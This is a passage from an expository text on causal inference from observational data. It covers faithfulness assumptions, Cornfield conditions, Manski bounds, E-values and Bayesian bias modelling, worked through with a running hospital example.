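A test result of "there is an effect" does not rule out an effect of zero. In the sealed-ticket model, a hidden factor fixes both treatment and outcome in advance, so the treatment has no effect, but the model can still match the observed distribution as closely as we like.

Neither argument applies to a randomised experiment, because randomisation removes the arrow from the confounder to the treatment. Measuring every confounder also restores the uniform guarantee if the confounders take only a few values. Even without hidden confounders, the guarantee can fail when the time order of the variables is unknown. Robins and colleagues give a four-variable example in which the direction of an arrow can be learned from the data as the sample grows without bound, but with no uniform guarantee.

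These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that discovery methods usually fail. Near-perfect cancellation may be rare. But an analyst who wants to say how far a particular estimate could be from the truth needs some reason to believe that the worst case doesn't apply.

### How probable is it that nothing confounds?

A Bayesian analyst can take into account how rarely confounding leaves almost no correlation. Suppose we find a correlation of zero between X and Y among 10,000 people. One explanation is that neither an effect nor confounding connects X and Y. Another is that hidden factors affect both and happen to leave almost no correlation, whether or not X affects Y. For simplicity, assume that in the confounded case every correlation from −1 to 1 was equally likely before we saw the data.

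The observed zero is then about 80 times as probable if nothing connects X and Y as it is under the other explanation. If we had considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, we would now be about 99 per cent sure that nothing connects them. If we had instead started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that nothing connects them, that probability would now be about 7 per cent, and we would need data on around 1.6 million people to reach even odds.

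Robins and Wasserman (1999), in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, turned this into a general objection to causal discovery. If the prior probability of no confounding stays fixed as the sample grows, the data eventually settle whether X causes Y whenever the two are independent. If that probability shrinks fast enough as the sample grows, the odds that X causes Y never become decisive, even under faithfulness. Their later paper with Scheines and Spirtes explains that the shrinking prior represents an analyst who considers the absence of confounding very improbable relative to the amount of data at hand, not one whose prior changes as data arrive.

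Robins and Wasserman argue that this describes most researchers in epidemiology, economics and the social sciences. There are so many possible common causes that at least one of them very likely affects both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out small effects, and that even a fairly large association needs support from knowledge of the subject. In his lecture notes, Wasserman applies the point to the three-variable pattern, from which an analyst would have to conclude that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe".

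A defender can reply that the prior needn't be so pessimistic everywhere. Someone studying a machine with few parts may reasonably give the absence of confounding a probability of one in ten, and a moderate sample would then be informative. Robins and colleagues agree that the right prior depends on the subject. But choosing between one in ten and one in a million takes the kind of background knowledge that causal discovery was supposed to do without, which weakens the claim that general assumptions are enough.

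### Strong faithfulness

Another response is to exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed *λ-strong-faithfulness* for normally distributed variables. It requires every correlation to be larger than a fixed number λ, ignoring its sign, unless the diagram forces that correlation to be zero. The same applies to partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after adjusting for other variables. Setting λ = 0.01 excludes the cigarette example with c = −0.79, where the correlation is 0.009.

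Zhang and Spirtes proved that this restores the uniform guarantee for learning which diagrams are possible, however small λ is and even if there are hidden confounders. Estimates of the size of any effect those diagrams identify then have a uniform guarantee too. The proof is simple because no relevant correlation can be just above zero, so a large enough sample will distinguish all the nonzero ones from zero.

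Strong faithfulness also excludes weak effects, which are common. Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a weaker assumption, the *k-Constraint*, which requires only that a small partial correlation indicate a small direct effect. Under this assumption, an analyst has to report "no conclusion" more often, and the uniform guarantee in general holds only without hidden confounders. Spirtes and Zhang weakened the requirement again in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015). This version restricts only variables in groups of three that are all directly connected to one another. According to *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023), the analyst can determine the direction of fewer arrows as a result.

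Zhang and Spirtes defend strong faithfulness by pointing out that, for any given diagram and any smooth prior, we can make violations as improbable as we like by choosing a small enough λ. They do not argue that the assumption is plausible in practice. A smaller λ also requires more data, so it matters how quickly violations become rare as λ shrinks.

In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) found that near-violations of faithfulness become rare very slowly. Exact violations lie on surfaces, which have no volume, but near-violations fill a thin layer around each surface, which does have volume. A diagram with many variables has very many of these surfaces, often curved. Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random linear models at a time, drawing the strength of each arrow evenly from −1 to 1. The table gives their results for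 ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, next to the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a single correlation of size λ.

| λ | People needed | Models that violate λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 800 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 78,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 7.8 million | About 70% |

Even with millions of records, then, most of these small and sparse models would break the assumption. Adding variables or arrows increases the share that do. For tree-shaped diagrams with p variables, Uhler and colleagues proved that the share of violations is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1). With 101 variables and λ = 0.01, this minimum is 63 per cent.

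The simulations count a single small correlation anywhere in the diagram as a violation, even though it might not affect the arrow of interest, so the 70 and 90 per cent figures are not the share of causal conclusions that would be wrong. The percentages also depend on how strong causes tend to be. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak arrows, violations became much less common in trees, but the change made little difference in densely connected diagrams, where strong effects can still cancel. Counting only the correlations that matter most for a standard discovery algorithm reduced the violations only slightly. The results still undermine the argument that violations are too improbable to worry about. That argument holds for exact cancellation, but a finite sample can't distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation.

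The problem largely disappears if the analyst knows the time order of the variables and has measured every common cause, because testing for an arrow between two variables no longer depends on whether effects along several paths cancel. But these are assumptions about the particular subject rather than general ones.

### Scoring discovery methods without knowing the answer

Researchers could avoid some of these arguments by checking how often discovery methods are right. As with methods that estimate effects, they mostly have to use simulations to do this. *CausalArena* (2026), a collection of tests for discovery methods, describes simulations as the main option for large-scale evaluation. Researchers can also test the methods on real systems with known causes, such as laboratory devices whose controls they can change, but the results may not apply to patients or voters.

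*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the simulation. It compares a version of LiNGAM with FLOP, a method that searches for diagrams with the best BIC, on simulated datasets of 50 variables and 1,000 records. The data met all of LiNGAM's assumptions. FLOP uses only correlations, so it cannot distinguish between diagrams that imply the same independences, and in this comparison it chose among them at random. FLOP still made fewer mistakes on randomly generated diagrams, because few other diagrams implied the same independences and it had little to guess.

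When the variables in the true diagram were connected in a line with no colliders, 50 diagrams implied the same independences, and LiNGAM did better than FLOP. FLOP also did worse when the diagrams had more arrows, and LiNGAM did worse when the noise was close to normal. A much cruder method, which sorts the variables by variance and assumes that causes vary less than their effects, did well when the simulated effects were strong. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that no set of simulations can be neutral, because removing a feature that favours one method creates conditions that favour another.

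Kugler and colleagues also question the special status of faithfulness. An alternative, *covariance-faithfulness*, requires only that zero correlations and zero partial correlations reflect missing connections in the diagram. Suppose X₂ = X₁ + noise and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + noise, where X₁ and the noise terms are non-normal with variance 1. X₂ affects X₃ directly, yet their correlation is zero, so covariance-faithfulness fails. Ordinary faithfulness holds because the two variables are still dependent in a way that correlation doesn't measure. In other cases, covariance-faithfulness holds and ordinary faithfulness fails. Researchers cannot test either assumption with data, and Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason why researchers prefer one over the other. They also report that Olko and colleagues, in *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), found that strong faithfulness becomes rarer as diagrams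 get denser in nonlinear models, as it does in linear ones.

An earlier proposal, *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023), tests discovery algorithms on real data without a known answer. The test runs an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checks whether the resulting diagrams can all be true. If the algorithm finds that A causes B when it has data on C, but that B causes A when it has data on D instead, at least one of the answers is wrong. Faller and colleagues prove that such conflicts can expose false conclusions, whether they come from broken assumptions or too little data. They describe passing the test as only necessary for good performance, but argue that it is strong evidence when compatibility places tight restrictions on the data.

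The strength of that evidence depends on which mistakes would produce a conflict. In the example where smoking is harmless but tax, stress and clean air imitate an effect, the data match those from a world where smoking damages the lungs. An algorithm run on any subset of the three variables would give the same answers in both worlds, so its answers would be equally compatible whether the conclusion is true or false.

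## The view that the possible error can be bounded

An analyst who cannot measure the error in a causal estimate may still be able to put an upper limit on it. Attempts to do this go back to the 1950s, when statisticians were arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's answer

By 1958, many studies had found that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered random assignment in agricultural experiments, thought these studies only repeated the same kind of evidence. Fisher (1958) explained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that random assignment rules out a common cause "at a blow". But nobody could make a thousand randomly chosen teenagers smoke thirty cigarettes a day, so smoking and cancer could still have a common cause, which Fisher suggested might be a person's genes.

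Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that smoking habits differed clearly in 24 per cent of 51 pairs of identical male twins, compared with about half of 31 fraternal pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher then produced data on 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, of whom 23 had similar smoking habits. This was good evidence about smoking, but it didn't show that the same genes cause lung cancer, or how strongly genes affect either one.

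Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues took up the question of size in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless and a factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have X. If the risk without X is r, the average risk is r[1 + p₁(k − 1)] among smokers and r[1 + p₀(k − 1)] among non-smokers. The risk ratio that a study would find is therefore

RR = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

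Without the two 1s, this fraction would equal p₁/p₀. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than one makes it smaller, so RR must be less than p₁/p₀. To produce a false risk ratio of 9, X has to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

This condition cannot be met if more than one non-smoker in nine has the gene, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would then need to have it. The gene must also multiply the risk by more than 9, since the top of the fraction is at most k and the bottom is at least 1. Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, notes that later authors proved this second condition, although textbooks often credit Cornfield with it. A gene that only just meets both conditions is not enough. For example, if 5 per cent of non-smokers had a gene that raised the risk twentyfold, about 87 per cent of smokers would need to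 have it.

Cornfield and his colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested", according to the abstract that Schield reproduces. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes how they used animal experiments, the roughly sixtyfold risk among heavy smokers and the timing of deaths as well as the inequality. One critic had suggested that the way people were selected into the studies made smokers look less healthy than non-smokers. If so, the gap in death rates should have narrowed as the studies went on, but the association was stronger in the later years.

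The same algebra works for differences in risk. If X changes the risk by d, and smoking does nothing, the observed difference is (p₁ − p₀) × d. In World 2, the version of the hospital example in which the treatment is useless and doctors favoured mild cases, mild disease was 40 points more common among treated patients and raised the recovery rate by 50 points. The formula gives an error of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the entire 20-point estimate.

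Cornfield's team derived this formula but saw no use for it. Poole argues that it could have helped with heart disease, where smokers' risk was only 1.7 times that of non-smokers. In a survey, smokers were 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to say they very often felt like smashing things, so on the ratio scale bad temper might have explained the association. But only 2.0 per cent of smokers and 0.8 per cent of non-smokers said this, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The risk of fatal heart disease differed by 1.3 points, so bad temper could not have produced the whole difference even if everyone who had it had died of heart disease as a result.

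Ratios have an advantage when the factor has more than two levels, as a gene with three variants does. Ding and VanderWeele (2014) proved in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* that the conditions on differences become weaker as the number of levels grows, while those on ratios stay the same.

### Bounds from the data alone

Cornfield's argument requires a large risk ratio. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), the economist Charles Manski asked what the data imply about an effect of any size if we assume nothing about confounding.

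Half of the hospital's patients were treated, and 60 per cent of those recovered. Anything from 0 to 100 per cent of the rest might have recovered with the treatment. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been between 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 per cent and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 per cent. The same reasoning gives a range of 20 to 70 per cent if nobody had taken it. The effect is therefore between 30 − 70 = −40 and 80 − 20 = +60 percentage points.

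These *Manski bounds* contain the true effect no matter how the doctors chose treatments, so they contain the true effects in all three worlds (+20, 0 and −10). Without the records, we would know only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points, so the records halve the range.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 points wide. The share of untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment is unknown, which adds P(A = 0) to the width. The share of treated patients who would have recovered without it is also unknown, which adds P(A = 1), and the two add up to one. The range also always includes zero. In this example, the treatment could have harmed only the treated patients who stayed ill and the untreated patients who recovered. Each group is 20 per cent of all patients, so the lower end is −40. The treatment could have helped only the other 60 per cent, so the upper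 end is +60. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error at each end, which is about 2 points here. For an outcome with no maximum, such as earnings, the data alone give no finite bounds.

The analyst has to make assumptions to get a narrower range. One possible assumption is that the treatment never harms anyone, so that Y(1) is at least as good as Y(0) for every patient. The untreated patients who recovered would then also have recovered with the treatment, and the treated patients who stayed ill would have stayed ill without it, so the lower bound rises to zero. Another is that the doctors tended to treat patients with a better prognosis, so that the treated group would have done at least as well as the untreated group with or without the treatment.

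| Assumption | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| Treatment never harms | 0 to +60 |
| Doctors favoured patients with a better prognosis | −40 to +20 |
| Both | 0 to +20 |
| Doctors favoured patients with a worse prognosis | +20 to +60 |

With both assumptions, the range is only 20 points wide. But in World 3 the treatment lowers recovery by 10 points, so the assumption that it never harms is false and the range of 0 to +20 does not include the true effect. The last row shows how much the range depends on which patients the doctors favoured. The simple estimate of 20 points is the largest possible effect if they favoured healthier patients and the smallest if they favoured sicker ones.

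### Limiting the doctors' hidden reasons

Manski's widest bounds allow for the possibility that doctors treated exactly the patients who would recover. Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician, proposed ruling out such extremes by setting a limit, Γ (gamma), on how much hidden factors can affect who gets treated. If Γ = 2, the odds of treatment for two patients who look alike in the records can differ by at most a factor of two. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

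*Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2023) uses a related limit from Zhiqiang Tan. Under Tan's limit, hidden factors can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ relative to the average for similar patients. Any population that satisfies Rosenbaum's limit also satisfies Tan's with the same Γ.

Under Tan's version with Γ = 1.5, any kind of patient at the hospital can be at most 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other. Since 40 per cent of the treated stayed ill, at most 60 per cent of the untreated would have stayed ill with the treatment, and at least 40 per cent would have recovered. Similarly, at most 60 per cent of the treated would have recovered without it. In this worst case, the recovery rate is 50 per cent whether everyone or nobody is treated, so the effect is zero.

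| Γ | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +20 |
| 1.2 | +12 to +27 |
| 1.5 | 0 to +33 |
| 2 | −10 to +40 |
| 3 | −20 to +47 |
| No limit | −40 to +60 |

The table runs from the exchangeability assumption at the top to Manski's bounds at the bottom. An analyst who is confident that Γ is at most 1.2 can conclude that the treatment works. In World 2 the analyst would be wrong about Γ, because mild patients' odds of treatment were 7 to 3, or 2.33 times the average.

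Jin and colleagues report that recent studies often consider values of Γ from 1 to 5, and that the plausible range often depends on knowledge of the subject. They also calculate how large Γ must be to explain away an apparent benefit to one person. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, about 7 per cent of students showed evidence of a benefit that would remain even if Γ were 2.

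### The E-value

Γ describes only the link between the hidden factor and the treatment. A factor that strongly affects treatment but barely affects recovery causes little bias, so other methods set bounds on both links.

Cornfield's formula leads to one of them. Let g be how many times as common X is among the treated, so that p₁ = g × p₀. For fixed g and k, the false risk ratio grows with p₀ and is largest when every treated person has X, at p₀ = 1/g. Substituting that value gives

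largest false risk ratio = g × k / (g + k − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) proved in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the same limit holds for any number of hidden confounders with any number of levels, whether or not the treatment works. In this general case, g and k are the largest ratios between any levels of the hidden confounders. Dividing the observed risk ratio by this limit gives the smallest true risk ratio that such confounding allows.

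The *E-value* is the point at which g and k are equal and just large enough to explain away the whole association. Setting both to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the ninefold risk from smoking, E is about 17.5. For the hospital, RR is 60/40 = 1.5 and E is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. Even if the treatment had no effect, a hidden factor could produce the hospital's result if it were 2.37 times as common among treated patients as among untreated patients and multiplied the chance of recovery by 2.37.

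In World 2 the hidden factor is severity. Mild disease is 70/30 = 2.33 times as common among treated patients, and it multiplies the chance of recovery by 75/25 = 3. The first ratio is slightly below the E-value of 2.37, but severity can still explain the result because its stronger link with recovery makes up for its weaker link with treatment. The limit is 2.33 × 3/(2.33 + 3 − 1) = 1.62, which is above the observed 1.5. An analyst who required both ratios to reach 2.37 would wrongly conclude that severity cannot explain the result.

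The limit is a worst case. If mild disease had the same two ratios but occurred in 7 per cent of treated and 3 per cent of untreated patients, it would produce a false risk ratio of only 1.08.

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) proposed that every observational study of causes report the E-value or use another sensitivity analysis. The paper introduced the E-value and defined it as a minimum: if a hidden confounder's risk ratios with the treatment and with the outcome are both smaller than the E-value, that confounder cannot account for the whole association. In one example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had not adjusted for the mother's smoking. If smoking were twice as common among the mothers who used formula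 and quadrupled the risk of death, it could have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 1.6, so adjusting for smoking would still leave a ratio of at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.3 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of the interval.

They contrast this with two weaker associations. Breastfeeding is associated with a 20 per cent lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. The association with ovarian cancer in the mother has a larger p-value, 0.006, but also a larger E-value, 3.4. The leukaemia association is therefore less likely to be due to chance but easier to explain by confounding.

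### Comparison with measured confounders

An E-value of 2.37 means little to someone who has no idea how strong hidden confounders usually are. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett addressed this in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), which measures confounding by shares of variance. Their *robustness value* is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce a regression estimate to zero. With f² = R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the treatment explains after adjustment for the measured variables,

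robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

In the hospital, treatment explains 4 per cent of the variation in recovery, so f² is 0.042 and the robustness value is 18 per cent. Severity in World 2 explains 16 per cent of the variation in treatment, which is below that threshold, and 22 per cent of the remaining variation in recovery, which is again above it.

Measured variables also explain shares of variance, so an analyst can compare a hidden confounder with them. Suppose the hospital had recorded age, and age explained 2 per cent of the variation in treatment and 4 per cent in recovery. A hidden confounder of the same strength would move the 20-point estimate by only about 3 points. The analyst might say that a confounder would have to be several times as strong as age to explain the result, and this would be true in World 2, where severity is that confounder.

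The comparison therefore helps only if hidden confounders are no stronger than measured ones, or stronger by no more than a stated multiple. This assumption is sometimes reasonable, because researchers who plan a study try to measure the most important causes first. But researchers who use hospital records or insurance claims can use only what others recorded. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks may affect treatment more than anything in the file.

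Analysts can also get the comparison wrong. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) reports an E-value of 1.96 and says it exceeds the strength of every measured variable, the strongest of which explained 11 per cent of the variation in blood pressure. But an E-value is never below 1 and a share of variance is never above 1, so every E-value would pass this comparison. The paper also gives a higher E-value, 2.18, for the lower end of the confidence interval. That is impossible, because the lower end is closer to no effect and weaker confounding could explain it away.

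### Criticism of routine E-values

The hospital's E-value is 2.37 in all three worlds, including World 1, which has no confounding. Its robustness value and the Γ needed to explain away the estimate are also the same in each world. These three measures only re-express the observed association, and the strength of the actual confounding cannot be determined from the data.

In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show how far apart the two can be. They used records on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether common painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. For the exercise, they assumed that 14 measured variables were the only confounders, so that the fully adjusted risk ratio of 1.15 was the true one. They then hid the variables and checked what an analyst would have found without them.

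With all 14 variables hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24, which is only 7 per cent too high, and the E-value was 1.79. But the actual values of g and k were 9.93 and 261. They were so large because each compares the most extreme combinations of the 14 variables, such as patients at the highest risk on every variable and patients at the lowest. An analyst who put the true values into the formula would have learned only that the real risk ratio was at least 0.13. As Sjölander and Greenland adjusted for more of the variables, the bias fell to zero, but the E-value also fell, from 1.79 to 1.57. This illustrates VanderWeele and Ding's earlier warning that E-values from studies with different adjustments aren't directly comparable.

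Some critics argue that E-values can give false reassurance, because many weak confounders can add up. Suppose ten independent factors each occur in 60 per cent of exposed people and 40 per cent of unexposed people, and each multiplies the risk of a rare disease by 1.5. Together they produce a false risk ratio of 2.2. The E-value would be 3.9, which would reassure a reader who imagined a single confounder. Other critics, whom Sjölander and Greenland quote, call E-values for unknown confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia", because unsuspected confounders have rarely overturned a plausible finding in epidemiology.

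Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed published papers with E-values and found that few acknowledged confounding as a threat to their results. The E-values in those few were about as large as in the rest, so the size of the E-value doesn't seem to have determined the conclusion. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* warns that automatic calculation may become an excuse not to think about confounding. It recommends examining how a study handled the known confounders and which unknown ones are likely in that field. But the usual practice of not reporting an E-value may be worse. Of 69 comparison papers that Blum and colleagues took from the same journals, 52 apparently didn't discuss hidden confounding at all.

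### Arguing about a stated number

Defenders of these methods accept that analysts cannot learn the strength of hidden confounding from the data. Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" in their title applies to statements about how strong confounding would have to be to explain away a result. Saying how strong it actually is requires an assumption. They see an advantage in making the dispute about a stated number, because a critic then has to argue that a confounder is strong enough to explain the result, not just that one might exist. VanderWeele and Ding leave it to readers and other researchers to judge whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

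This worked well for smoking, because a gene more than nine times as common among smokers would have been hard to overlook. Many current studies find much weaker associations. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that death rates in American counties are about 9 per cent higher when air pollution is 9 micrograms per cubic metre rather than 5. The E-value is 1.40, and it isn't hard to think of differences between counties that might be that strong. In a commentary that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke points out that a small association is not necessarily confounded, but researchers need other evidence, such as experiments on the biological mechanism.

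Researchers have recently tried to make the argument about plausibility more specific. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments that change over time, which lets analysts see when during follow-up a hidden confounder would bias the estimate most. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) uses language models to suggest plausible hidden confounders and calculate E-values. The suggestions can point researchers to variables they could measure, but researchers still have to find out how strong a confounder each one is.

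Even if we correctly judge that confounding could not explain away an effect, its size remains uncertain. With a Γ of 1.2, the hospital's treatment works, but the benefit could be 12 points or 27. At Microsoft, an observational estimate passed a sensitivity check but still turned out to be the wrong size. The E-value also covers only confounding, so a study with a high E-value can still be wrong because of faulty records or patients dropping out.

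The bounds also do not show which values inside them are more likely. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes replacing the threshold with the probability that confounding exceeds it. Calculating that probability requires a prior probability for each possible strength of confounding.

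## The view that the possible error can be given a probability

Bayesian analysts go beyond bounds by giving the bias a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible size of the bias before they see the results. Combining this prior with the data gives a *posterior distribution* for the treatment effect. From this the analyst reports a *credible interval*, a range that contains the effect with, say, 95 per cent probability. The interval can allow for bias as well as sampling error.

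### How the variances add

The calculation starts from a simple equation:

estimate = effect + bias + sampling error

Suppose the analyst thinks the bias is about m, give or take a standard deviation of τ, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of s. If both follow a normal distribution, they are independent, and the analyst has no prior view of the effect, then the posterior distribution of the effect is also normal, with

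mean = estimate − m

variance = s² + τ²

For the hospital with 2,000 patients, the estimate is 20 percentage points and s is 2.2. An analyst who considers upward and downward bias equally likely might choose m = 0 and τ = 10. The total standard deviation is then √(2.2² + 10²) = 10.2 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 16–24 points to about 0–40 points.

| Patients | Interval for sampling error only | Interval with bias included |
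|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10.4 to 50.4 | −16.1 to 56.1 |
| 200 | 6.4 to 33.6 | −3.8 to 43.8 |
| 2,000 | 15.7 to 24.3 | −0.1 to 40.1 |
| 200,000 | 19.6 to 20.4 | 0.4 to 39.6 |

With a hundred times as many patients, the ordinary interval becomes ten times narrower, but the interval that includes bias shrinks by only about half a point at each end, because nearly all of its variance already comes from τ at 2,000 patients.

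The interval also depends on m. An analyst who suspects that doctors mostly treated milder cases might expect an upward bias of 15 points, again with a standard deviation of 10. The interval would then run from about −15 to 25 points.

### Several biases at once

In 2005 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland advocated *multiple-bias modelling*, which puts confounding, selection and measurement error into a single model with a prior for each. His example was a pooled analysis of studies on household magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia. He argued that conventional studies had added less and less to what was known since the early 1990s, because sampling error was no longer the main source of doubt.

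Instead of guessing the total bias, an analyst can assign probabilities to the things that produce it. For hidden severity in the hospital, a simulation based on Cornfield's formula for differences could go as follows:

1. Draw the difference in the share of mild cases between treated and untreated patients at random from 0 to 40 points.
2. Draw the effect of mild disease on recovery at random from 0 to 50 points.
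3. Multiply the two to get the bias, subtract it from the 20-point estimate, and add a random draw for sampling error.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The average bias is 5 points, and the interval runs from roughly 4 to 22. This interval excludes zero, so it is wrong in World 2, where the treatment does nothing. The analyst's ranges included World 2's values, a difference of 40 points and an effect of 50. But both values are the maximums of their ranges, and a simulation that draws them separately almost never produces both together. Wide ranges for each quantity can therefore still imply a narrow range for the bias.

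Other biases contribute in the same way. If confounding has a standard deviation of 8 points, faulty records 4 and patients lost to follow-up 4, the total standard deviation is √(64 + 16 + 16) = 9.8 points if the three are independent. But they may be correlated. If severely ill patients were both less likely to get the treatment and more likely to disappear from the records, the two biases could reinforce each other. With perfect positive correlation between all three, the total would be 16 points.

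Some of these priors can be based on evidence, for example from re-examining patients to check the records. For an unrecorded confounder, the analyst usually has only expert opinion and experience from other studies.

### Why the data do not update the bias

In a Bayesian analysis, data normally correct a poor prior, but the hospital's records largely cannot, because they depend only on the sum of the effect and the bias. An analyst might give Worlds 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Any set of records is equally likely in all three worlds, so these probabilities stay the same however many patients the records cover.

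Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general form. Let φ stand for everything that determines the distribution of the data, and λ for whatever makes no difference to the data once φ is fixed. For any dataset D,

P(λ | φ, D) = P(λ | φ)

In the hospital example, φ is the effect plus the bias, and λ is the bias. The records show that φ is about 20 points, but the prior alone determines how much of that is effect and how much is bias.

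The data can still change an analyst's opinion of the bias indirectly, if the analyst has a prior view of the effect. An analyst who expects drugs of this type to change recovery by around zero, give or take 10 points, would find an estimate of 20 points surprising. If their prior for the bias is equally wide, they would attribute about 10 of the 20 points to bias. But this split comes from their belief about drugs, and data from 200,000 patients would lead to almost the same split.

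This kind of learning is easily mistaken for evidence about an assumption, as an example from Gustafson shows. In an HIV survey of 787 people, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 results were missing. If the people with missing results resemble the others, prevalence is about 6.9 per cent. If not, it could be anywhere from 6.6 to 11.2 per cent. Gustafson gave the assumption that they do a prior probability of 50 per cent, and the data raised it to 79 per cent, even though no data can test the assumption.

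The probability rose because so few results were missing. Under one model's prior, a missing share near one half was most likely, while under the model that assumed resemblance, every share was equally likely. A missing share of 5 per cent therefore favoured the model that assumed resemblance. If half the results had been missing, the same calculation would have lowered that model's probability to 40 per cent, but neither missing share is evidence about whether the missing people were infected.

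Gustafson also calculated that hedging such an assumption reduces the typical error by 16 per cent, compared with never making it, when the assumption holds in about half of all cases, as the prior supposes. When the assumption never holds, hedging increases the error by 12 per cent.

### When a 95% interval is right 95% of the time

*On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) examined how often these intervals contain the truth. If the true values across a series of studies follow the investigators' prior, 95% credible intervals contain the truth exactly 95% of the time, at any sample size. For the hospital's interval of 0 to 40 points, this condition requires the biases in comparable studies to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10.

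The result is much less reassuring for any one truth, because the chance that the interval contains the true effect goes to either 100 per cent or zero as the sample grows. With τ = 10, the interval eventually contains the true effect if the bias is smaller than 19.6 points and misses it if the bias is larger. In World 1 the interval always contains the true effect. In World 2, where the bias is 20 points, it does so in about half of samples of 2,000 patients but in fewer than 4 per cent of samples of 200,000. In World 3 it almost never does at either size.

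Gustafson proved that in a large sample the interval has the same 5 per cent chance, under the prior, of missing the true value whether the recorded figures are typical or surprising. An analyst therefore has no reason to be more confident in the interval when the figures turn out as expected.

Statisticians also disagree about how much weight to give a probability distribution over the effects inside the bounds. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that, as the sample grows, the posterior uses the data "only to locate an identifiable region", and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it. In the hospital that region is the range from −40 to +60 points. If the analyst considers every effect in it equally likely, the 95% credible interval is −37.5 to +57.5, which leaves out values at both ends that the data cannot rule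 out. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples credible intervals typically lie inside the region, whereas conventional confidence intervals extend slightly beyond it. Gustafson considers it a strength that the Bayesian interval can favour some values over others, and describes Moon and Schorfheide as more cautious.

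### The illusion of learning

The same formula can support a much harsher view of observational research. Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2004), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Research*, asked how much an observational study should change the conclusions of someone who already has an experiment. Let e be the standard error of the experiment. The best combination of the two estimates gives the observational study a weight of

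e² / (e² + s² + τ²)

and gives the experiment the rest. If nothing is known about the bias, τ is infinite and the weight is zero, however many people are in the study.

Suppose a small trial at the hospital has 100 patients in each group, and 53 recover in the treated group and 48 in the untreated group. The trial's estimate of the effect is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.1, whereas the estimate from the hospital's records was 20 points.

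| Standard deviation of the bias (τ) | Weight on the records | Combined estimate | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 18.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 32% | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 5% | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| No limit | 0% | 5.0 | 7.1 |

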